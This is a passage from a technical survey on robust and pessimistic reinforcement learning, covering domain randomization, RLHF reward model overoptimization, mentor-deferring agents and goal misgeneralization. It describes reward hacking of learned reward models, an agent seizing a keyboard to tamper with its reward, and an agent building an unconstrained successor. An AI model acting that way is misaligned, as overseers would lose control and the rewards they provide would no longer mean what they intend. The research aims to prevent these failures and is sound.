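The proofs assume that the real system is linear and that the only errors come from limited data. They do not cover a simulator that leaves something out, such as the dust in the factory, although robustness to such gaps is a main reason roboticists randomize.

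### Choosing the ranges

The bound for domain randomization includes a term for the spread of the sampled systems. This term goes to zero only if the sampling range shrinks as data accumulate.

A simple example shows how training over a wide range reduces precision. A robot arm corrects its position by commanding k times its error. The motor delivers b times the command, so a fraction 1 − bk of the error remains. On the real robot b = 1, and k = 1 would remove the error completely. If training draws b uniformly from 1 − w to 1 + w, the k that minimizes the average squared error is 1/(1 + w²/3), which is less than 1 and so leaves some error on the real robot.

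| Range of motor strength b | Best k | Error left on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.923 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.787 | 21.3% |

Even though every range centres on the true value, the arm becomes cautious because a strong motor would overshoot badly. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) reports that domain randomization tends to make policies too conservative when the dynamics or rewards vary widely. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) cites experiments in which varying the camera's position helped a policy transfer to a real robot, but varying it too much made transfer worse.

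Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, advises engineers to measure the important dynamics first and randomize only what remains uncertain. Lee also advises them to preserve the links between parameters, since drawing each one independently can produce impossible robots. Rectangular sets have the same problem because they also treat linked uncertainties as independent.

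Fixed ranges need no data from the real robot. Adaptive methods, which *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) reviews, adjust the ranges during training, and the most advanced use real-world data to do so. When a simulator comes from a small dataset, engineers can also build an ensemble by refitting it to many random resamples of the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used such an ensemble to choose between learning algorithms. In two-option bandit problems, picking the algorithm with the best average over the ensemble led to lower regret than relying on a single fitted simulator, because it favoured algorithms that explored more. But the ensemble's spread reflects only sampling error, so it would not cover the dust either.

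Randomization sometimes helps agents handle changes they did not see in training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) randomized the observations, actions and rewards in the training data of tool-using language-model agents, but not the tools' responses. The training still closed 27% of the performance gap caused by faulty tool responses.

### Policies that work out which simulator they are in

A policy with memory can avoid much of the loss of precision. Suppose the arm was trained on the middle range but its real motor has a strength of 0.6. Its first correction leaves 45% of the error, from which the policy can infer that b = 0.6. It can then command the remaining error divided by 0.6, which brings the arm to the target. A policy without memory would correct the same cautious fraction of the error again and still have 20% of the original error after two moves.

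Domain randomization with one simulator per episode is a Bayes-adaptive problem. Engineers give the policy a short history of observations and actions, or use a recurrent network that carries information from step to step. Neither helps unless the history contains measurements that are informative about the simulator.

Lee describes a common scheme in which the simulator gives a teacher policy the true friction, contact forces and other hidden quantities during training. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from the measurements that a real robot would have. If those measurements cannot reveal what the teacher relied on, the student cannot copy the teacher exactly and has to learn a cautious response instead.

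How often randomized values should change depends on whether the policy should adapt to them or ignore them. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that changing the background or camera position in every frame, instead of once per episode, raised success on real robots by roughly 3–8%. The policy should ignore these visual details. To adapt to the robot's mass, however, it needs the mass to stay fixed long enough to identify it.

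*AdaptManip* (2026) combined randomization with memory to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to lift and carry boxes. The simulator varied the robot's mass, ground friction and control settings, and the box's size, mass, centre of mass and friction against the table. A recurrent network trained alongside the policy estimated the box's position from noisy observations. After a check in a second simulator, the policy ran on the real robot without further tuning.

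One successful transfer doesn't show how much of the success came from randomization and how much from the estimator. In the manipulation study, which makes a more direct comparison, policies trained without any randomization had low success rates both on real robots and in simulated scenes unlike their training scenes.

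## Pessimism about learned reward models

In the problems so far, the agent mostly knew its reward and was unsure how the environment would respond. Chatbot developers have the opposite problem. They can see exactly what the language model writes, but they have no formula for how good a response is, so they estimate the reward from human judgements. Training then pushes the model towards responses whose reward is overestimated.

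### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as follows:

1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, to these comparisons. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer response a to response b is 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance.
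3. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to raise its average score, minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the model before this step.

Each prompt is a state and each response is an action, so the problem usually involves a single decision. It is also offline, because the comparisons are a fixed dataset. As the language model changes, it starts to write responses unlike any that people compared, and their scores may be badly wrong. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that collecting fresh comparisons during training reduces this problem but is costly and often impractical.

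### When the score rises and quality falls

Overoptimization means raising the learned reward so far that true quality falls. Measuring it with human judges is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

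The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. When they sampled n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score therefore peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

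The optimizer's curse alone cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality. Responses that score 4 points above the mean are then only 2 points better than the mean on average, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to be distributed differently among the highest-scoring responses.

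In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not improve quality at any given distance from the original model, although Gao and his co-authors warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of overoptimization in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of responses did not eliminate it.

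Newer work asks how far a given amount of data lets developers optimize. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. If p is 1%, going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million raises the limit set by the data by only 24%. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, a law of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in their results.

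### Lower confidence bounds on reward

The pessimism principle applies directly if the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) estimate the weights, construct a confidence region around them, and choose the policy with the highest reward under the worst weights in the region. As in linear MDPs, this penalizes feature combinations that are rare in the data.

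Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so comparing two responses that share a feature gives none about that feature's weight. A naive penalty for this uncertainty could be enormous, even though the weight does not affect the choice between the two responses. Zhu et al. therefore measure each response's features relative to a reference point, and suggest using the most common feature values in the data as that point.

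Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that trusts the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. With high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. But they acknowledge that their method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network.

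### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a rough substitute for the confidence region. Developers train several reward models and score each response by either the models' lowest score or their average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose three reward models give a familiar response scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an unusual one 4.0, 3.5 and 0.5. The unusual response has the higher average, 2.7 against 2.0, but its lowest score is 0.5, against 1.9 for the familiar response. A developer who uses the minimum therefore prefers the familiar response. Subtracting half the variance from each average gives the same choice, with scores of about 2.0 for the familiar response and 1.5 for the unusual one.

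The variance penalty is also a form of robust planning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the reward model's single score with a probability distribution over scores and derives a lower effective reward from the worst case under a KL penalty. If the distribution is normal, the earlier approximation for this penalty, the mean minus 1/(2λ) times the variance, is exact.

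Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that such rules help. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that they do not eliminate the problem, because the members of an ensemble can share errors. If all three reward models had learned to favour long answers, they might score a long, wrong answer 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and that answer would beat the familiar response under either rule. Training more models on the same comparisons would not fix the shared error.

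### Chi-squared regularization

Developers can limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy instead of estimating uncertainty for each response. The KL penalty already does this. Zhu and colleagues see their theory as support for it, but Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty is too weak.

Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. Under a new policy π, the average size of the error is at most √(C_π ε²), where C_π is the average, over π's own responses, of

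π(response) / π_ref(response)

This average equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, so a chi-squared penalty directly limits how much the errors can grow. KL divergence instead averages the logarithm of the ratio, which grows much more slowly when the policy makes a rare response common.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. In one version, the reference policy gives a response worth 0.5 half the time and a response worth 0 nearly all the rest of the time. It gives each of two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, once in 2,000 times. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then rank them in the wrong order. If it does, the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.072 gives the worthless rare response about half the time. With their penalty, which adds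 a chi-squared term to the KL term, the policy gives that response 0.4% of the time.

Doubling β reduces the KL policy's figure to 3%, so this case alone doesn't settle the argument. But they also construct a harder problem in which every β fails, because a small β lets the KL policy exploit errors and a large one keeps it too close to the reference.

The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the probability ratio. It has the usual guarantee for pessimism, which depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. The best version of the guarantee requires choosing β based on a coverage value that developers do not know.

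The guarantee also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of true rewards. This factor is about 22,000 for R = 5. It is so large because people choose a clearly better response almost every time, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular, so that no single score per response describes them. They also assume that the compared responses came from the reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic version of DPO that does not need this assumption.

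In a preliminary test, a language model with 1 billion parameters was trained to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the methods did about equally well, and the 0.7-point difference is within the margin of error. A bad setting does much less damage with χPO, partly because its penalty is stronger at the same β. χPO did not completely prevent overoptimization, since its win rate at β = 0.05 also fell with four epochs.

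### Choosing among sampled responses

Developers can use a reward model without further training by sampling N responses and returning the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain a bad one that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose 20% of responses are correct and get a score of 0.9 from the reward model, 0.1% are wrong but score 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0. Best-of-N returns a correct response 20% of the time with N = 1 and 97% of the time with N = 24. With N = 1,000 this falls to 37%, because the sample usually contains a wrong response that scores 1.

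Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that such a decline can happen in general. Their bound on the loss has one part that shrinks like 1/N and another that grows like ε√N. They propose a pessimistic alternative:

1. Draw N responses and give each a weight of max{0, (score − λ)/β}, with λ chosen so that the average weight is 1.
2. Go through the responses in random order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

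This rule applies a chi-squared penalty without retraining the model. It limits how much more likely any response can become, however large N is. In the example, with a large N, it returns a correct response 99.4% of the time when β = 0.1, but only 34% of the time when β = 1, because it then stays too close to ordinary sampling.

In tests with N = 8,192 and a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, the benefit of the pessimistic rule depended on the reward model. On GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems, best-of-N with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with taking a single response, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison used the best β for each task.

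Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this method is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual responses alike. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, and they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model, training the predictor only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

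| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, but on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response would have worked better. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the response rejected under the penalty was wrong and also lacked the required answer format. Penalizing unfamiliar responses is useful when typical responses tend to be right, but it would also count against an unusual solution that was better.

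*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as N grows, quality may rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. In the last case, a developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the later gain.

### Errors in the comparisons themselves

All these methods guard against scores that the data do not support well. They give no protection if annotators consistently prefer confident or flattering answers to accurate ones. The reward model would learn that preference from plenty of examples, all members of an ensemble would give such answers similar scores, and the answers would resemble the training data. More comparisons of the same kind would raise the lower confidence bound on a flattering answer's score.

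Experiments with a gold reward model cannot detect this problem because they treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Tests on mathematics problems can detect it because they check the answers independently, but few requests to a chatbot have answers that are as easy to check.

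## Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

An agent that learns by acting in the world may get only one attempt at an action it can't undo, whereas a chatbot can draft a thousand responses for a reward model to score before anyone reads one. Some researchers have therefore designed agents that are pessimistic about anything unfamiliar and can hand control to a mentor, which is a person or trusted program that can already act safely.

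### Why a thorough learner destroys itself

Most theories of exploration assume that an agent can recover from every mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple problem where this assumption fails. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which until it has chosen, so no learning method can guarantee a good outcome.

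A more modest goal is asymptotic optimality, which requires that, in every environment a computer program could simulate, the agent's expected future return approaches the best achievable from its current situation. Past mistakes don't count against the agent, so one stuck in a hole is optimal if it does as well as anything could there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent that meets even this goal will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

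Suppose a robot goes down an unlit stairwell three times and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches everything the robot has seen but gives maximum reward forever after the fourth attempt, so stopping at three is not optimal in that environment. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep trying every sequence of actions for as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If one of those sequences has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent is eventually destroyed with probability 1.

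The agent avoids destruction only if destruction becomes impossible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could find no way to destroy itself would have lost most of its ability to act. Their proof assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximum reward forever.

A Bayes-optimal agent can avoid this fate because it may stop exploring, but a bad prior can still lead it into a trap.

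Cohen and colleagues therefore aim only to match a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting the mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never defers. But when Mentee acts for itself, it maximizes expected return, which can still favour a new and dangerous action.

### The 2020 pessimistic agent

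Cohen and Hutter made the agent pessimistic as well. It starts with a prior over a very large class of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history so far. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy with the highest return under the worst of these models. That return is the policy's pessimistic value.
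3. It draws one world-model at random from its beliefs about the world and one policy from its beliefs about the mentor, and works out what that policy would earn in that world.
4. It asks the mentor to act if the result of step 3 beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise it follows the policy from step 2.

Suppose four models have probabilities of 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%, and only the last one predicts that the stairwell is deadly. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps only the first two models, so it ignores the danger. Raising β to 0.995 makes it keep all four, and it then stays out of the stairwell if any other plan has a better worst case.

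Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's return eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help goes to 0. They give no rate for either result.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent probably never causes such an event before the mentor does. The proof uses a world-model that agrees with the truth until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, this "doom" model and the true model make identical predictions, so if the doom model starts with a fraction c of the true model's probability, it keeps that fraction however much data the agent sees. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering the doom model, causing the event has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent then prefers some other action, or asks the mentor if every plan scores 0.

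The chance that this protection ever fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c·w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. If c = 0.001 and w = 0.01, keeping the chance below 1% takes a β of 0.9999999. The designers can lower that requirement by letting the mentor act alone for a while, so that the agent's belief in the true model grows before it takes over. With w = 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

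The designers don't even have to think of the event. The uncertainty sets of robust planning could not include a stairwell that nobody had listed as a state, but here the class already includes a model with the stairwell and one in which the stairwell is fatal.

The agent does more than imitate its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. The agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, however high β is. They also argue informally that it would outperform human mentors on many tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations support with 99% confidence.

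Another informal argument is that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator judges the agent's work and types in its reward. In one world-model, the reward is the operator's satisfaction. In another, it is whatever number is typed. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that retains both models values seizing the keyboard at the lower of their two predictions, which is presumably small. Cohen and Hutter do not claim that this argument is conclusive.

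### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an agent that maximizes ordinary expected return. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L. Once the agent has been receiving high rewards, a change could raise them only slightly but, under its prior, could lower them a great deal.

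Suppose L = 999 and a familiar plan reliably earns 0.9 per step. A new scheme would earn 1 per step with probability 99.9% and −999 per step, forever, with probability 0.1%. Its expected value is 0 per step, so the agent keeps to the familiar plan.

The agent hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, it is certain to do so if it sees at least a 0.2% chance of getting −999 forever no matter what it does. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often but for longer and longer stretches, because otherwise it might never discover a good strategy that only the mentor knows.

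Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps, out of the first T, at which the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), for any small ε above 0. The share of such steps therefore goes to 0, but it can do so slowly. In their schedule, a stretch of mentor control starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps. With γ = 0.98, mentors would still be in control about 54% of the time after a million steps, 15% after a billion and 2% after a trillion.

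The safety result covers simple events that have no precedent. An event is simple if a short program can read the history and tell whether the event has just occurred. Suppose the robot opens the stairwell door by sending a particular radio command. A program that looks for that command is short, so opening the door is a simple event. If the shortest such program has K bits, and

L ≥ 2^(K+C)

for a constant C that does not depend on the event, then the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor has done so.

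The agent's prior gives a program of k bits a weight of about 2^(−k). Some programs match the history until someone opens the door, then output −L forever. No past data contradicts these programs, because the door has always been shut. Their combined weight is small, but L is large enough to lower the value of opening the door to −1, so the agent doesn't open it. If something else opens it, the agent defers to a mentor, who can shut the agent down.

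Some events that trigger a handover are meaningless. A short program can also stop at step one million, so an agent with a very large L may defer to the mentor at that step even though nothing has changed.

The new agent is simpler than the 2020 one and can learn from several mentors. The results for it include a rate of learning, while those for the earlier agent gave only a limit. Its safety guarantee holds with certainty instead of only with some probability, and the L it needs does not depend on the real environment's complexity. The guarantee can also extend beyond the first occurrence. If L is a thousand times the threshold above, the agent leaves at least the first 36 occurrences to its mentors.

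### Where the guarantees could fail

The two performance results and the 2020 safety result all assume that the true environment is one of the agent's world-models. The safety proof for Golden Handcuffs does not need this assumption, because it relies only on programs that fit the history so far.

The assumption looks harmless when the class contains every computable environment, but no computer can calculate beliefs over that class. Cohen and Hutter show how to restrict it to models that run within a time limit. Ebtekar and Cohen say that the restricted version is still very slow, and they have not yet tested their agent in experiments. They hope that neural networks, which also seem to favour simple explanations, could stand in for the ideal prior. But the proofs depend on the agent never dismissing a possible disaster that its data can't rule out, and an ensemble of networks might dismiss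 one.

The mentors also have to avoid dangerous actions, though they don't need to be able to recognize them. This is easier than having to block each of the agent's mistakes, as a supervisor must in some other schemes. However, a mentor who is safe when acting alone may not be safe when taking over in the middle of something the agent started, just as a careful driver may still crash if handed the wheel at high speed on ice.

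Each extra bit in the description of a harmful event doubles the L required to prevent it, and the bound on how often the agent defers to the mentor for safety grows in proportion to L. Covering events whose descriptions are 20 bits longer therefore multiplies both the required L and the bound by about a million.

A harm can also combine familiar elements. If a mentor has driven fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones, driving fast on a wet floor is a simple event with no precedent, so the agent avoids it. But a fraud that consists of ordinary-looking payments may have no short description that distinguishes it from honest business. If a harm depends on something absent from both the agent's actions and its observations, no program can detect it from the history.

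The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it will not outperform every mentor if doing so would itself be a simple new event. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Models that describe only part of the world

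An agent that is small compared with the world can't hold an exact model of it, especially if the world contains other agents like itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each try to learn the other's strategy from a known class. A strategy that learns well against every strategy in the class usually lies outside the class, so at least one player faces an opponent it had not considered possible.

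Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, deals with this by letting each hypothesis leave part of the environment's behavior unspecified. A hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It is true if the environment's probabilities always stay within those sets, however they vary inside them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can describe how objects move with ordinary probabilities but can only set limits on what people will do.

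Each hypothesis implies a guaranteed return, which is the maxmin value over its sets. The learner aims to do at least as well, on average, as the best guarantee of any true hypothesis. If one path always has an expected reward of at least 0.7, the learner's average should approach 0.7 or better, even if it never learns why people sometimes block the path. In most robust reinforcement learning, the designers supply the uncertainty set, but here the learner has to learn it.

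Appel and Kosoy build their learner as a betting market. Each hypothesis acts as a bettor, betting against the market's predictions when they fall outside its sets. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth can never grow. If the predictions kept falling outside a true hypothesis's sets, that bettor's wealth would eventually exceed the total, which is impossible, so the predictions must come to fall within those sets. For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, total regret over T episodes grows like H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

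Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time method with √T regret for a special case with linear rewards and constraints. They also showed that several small extensions of that case are NP-hard.

The infra-Bayesian update rule removes the reversal in the Ellsberg urn with a hint. After the agent learns that the ball is not green, the usual calculation ignores that the bet on blue or green would have won on a green ball. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps that value as a constant in each model's score. With b blue balls in the urn, the bet on blue or green scores b/90 + (60 − b)/90, which is 2/3 for any b. The bet on red or green scores 30/90 + (60 − b)/90, which can be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore stays with its original bet, and the designer does not have to make the set of models rectangular.

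*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first working agent of this kind, for small problems without states. In one test, two slot-machine arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The table gives the median regret of agents that take the action with the highest value.

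| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent, correct prior | Bayesian agent, prior of 1% risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did well in risky worlds without needing a prior for the risk. In mostly safe worlds, its regret equaled the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which a maxmin robot also has on a floor that is probably dry.

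The regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners don't remove the need for a mentor, because they apply to settings where every round or episode offers the same guarantees again, so no early mistake can do permanent harm. Kosoy and Pathak's learner even explores optimistically, which would be dangerous in a world with traps.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) keeps the mentor and the traps but avoids Bayesian beliefs. The agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent aims to maximize the product of these payoffs. Small risks compound quickly, so an agent that survives each step with probability 99.9% has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

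The agent never observes these probabilities and can learn only by asking the mentor what to do. It relies on an assumption called local generalization, under which using the mentor's action from one situation in another adds risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. The agent can therefore reuse advice in similar situations and ask again when its situation is far from any it has asked about.

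Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They therefore require the mentor's policy to come from a class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. Then the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the number of steps grows, and the rate of asking goes to 0. Ordinary regret bounds guarantee much less, because an agent can make 1,000 fatal errors in a million steps and still have an average error rate of 0.1%.

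The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to earning reward in MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. It compares the agent's whole run with the mentor's run from the same starting state, so if the agent falls into a hole, its regret includes all the reward it loses afterwards. The average regret and the rate of asking both still go to 0. Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can even reach the best possible return if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but that result requires a finite number of states and hypotheses.

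These agents are much closer to being practical to run on a computer than the Bayesian ones, because they measure distances instead of weighing every possible world. But they can still need an enormous amount of experience. The regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

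The guarantee also depends on the measure of distance. If a robot's sensors give nearly the same readings on dry concrete and on clear ice, the robot will treat the ice as familiar and cross it without asking the mentor.

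## Worst-case training and behaviour outside the training distribution

Few agents can call on a mentor whenever something unfamiliar happens, so most engineers rely on training to prepare agents for it. The guarantee that worst-case training provides is narrower than the word "robust" suggests.

### What a robust guarantee covers

If a policy π has robust value v, then

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] ≥ v for every model P in 𝒰

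with the expectation taken under π and P. The inequality concerns average return, so a single run can go much worse. It also counts only the reward that the designers wrote down, and it assumes that the agent sees its state correctly. An agent can therefore do harm even if the mathematics is right.

The real environment may lie outside the set. Suppose the two-path robot plans for slip probabilities up to 0.3. The short path is worth at least 7, so the robot takes it. If someone spills oil and the slip probability rises to 0.9, the path is worth only 1. The agreement check that Danesh and colleagues run on data from the real site could catch such a mismatch before deployment. If widening the simulator's randomization never brings their value networks into agreement, they advise stopping and re-examining the randomization or the data. Several changes can also happen at once, and robustness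 to one kind need not extend to a combination, as *RobustRLlib* (2026) notes.

The reward may be wrong. Suppose the robot carries medicine and earns 10 for arriving upright. On a slippery floor, it could learn to drop the tray to keep its balance. The forecast of its return would be correct, but the patient would not get the medicine.

The robot may also misread its state. Suppose it takes the short path when the floor looks dry and the long path when it looks wet, and the chance of slipping on a wet floor is 0.9. Both floors are in the set, but if the camera mistakes the wet floor for a dry one, the robot earns 1 on average instead of 6. Engineers can add camera errors to the model, but this makes the problem partially observable and much harder to solve.

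The cautious action may be harmful. For example, a driverless car might stop on a level crossing because it is unsure whether the road ahead is clear. In its designers' models, moving is worth between −1 and 10 and standing still is always worth 0, so the maxmin choice is to stay put. If a train is coming, staying put is the worst thing the car could do, but the designers didn't allow for any uncertainty about the value of standing still.

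### The mouse and the cheese

An agent trained with the correct reward can also learn the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In almost every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns nearly the same reward as going to the cheese. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner will still run there efficiently when the cheese is somewhere else.

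A maze is revealing if the mouse can lose a substantial amount of reward by pursuing the wrong goal there. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training mazes is revealing, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, this policy may pursue the wrong goal. Heading for the corner is optimal in all the other mazes and loses at most 1 in the revealing ones, so the average loss is at most α, and so at most ε.

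With α = 1% and ε = 0.02, a corner-seeking mouse passes. If 90% of the mazes after training are revealing and the mouse loses 0.8 in each, its average return is then 0.72 below the best possible. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which goal an agent learns also depends on other factors.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then put them in mazes with two objects, some with colours or shapes the agents had never seen. The agents behaved consistently enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and goals from a first stage of training often persisted after a second stage that rewarded something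 else.

The rarity of revealing mazes stops mattering if training minimizes the largest regret instead of maximizing the average return. The proof is short:

1. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can act optimally in every maze. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze.
3. Its average regret is then at most ε under any distribution of mazes, including the one it meets after training.

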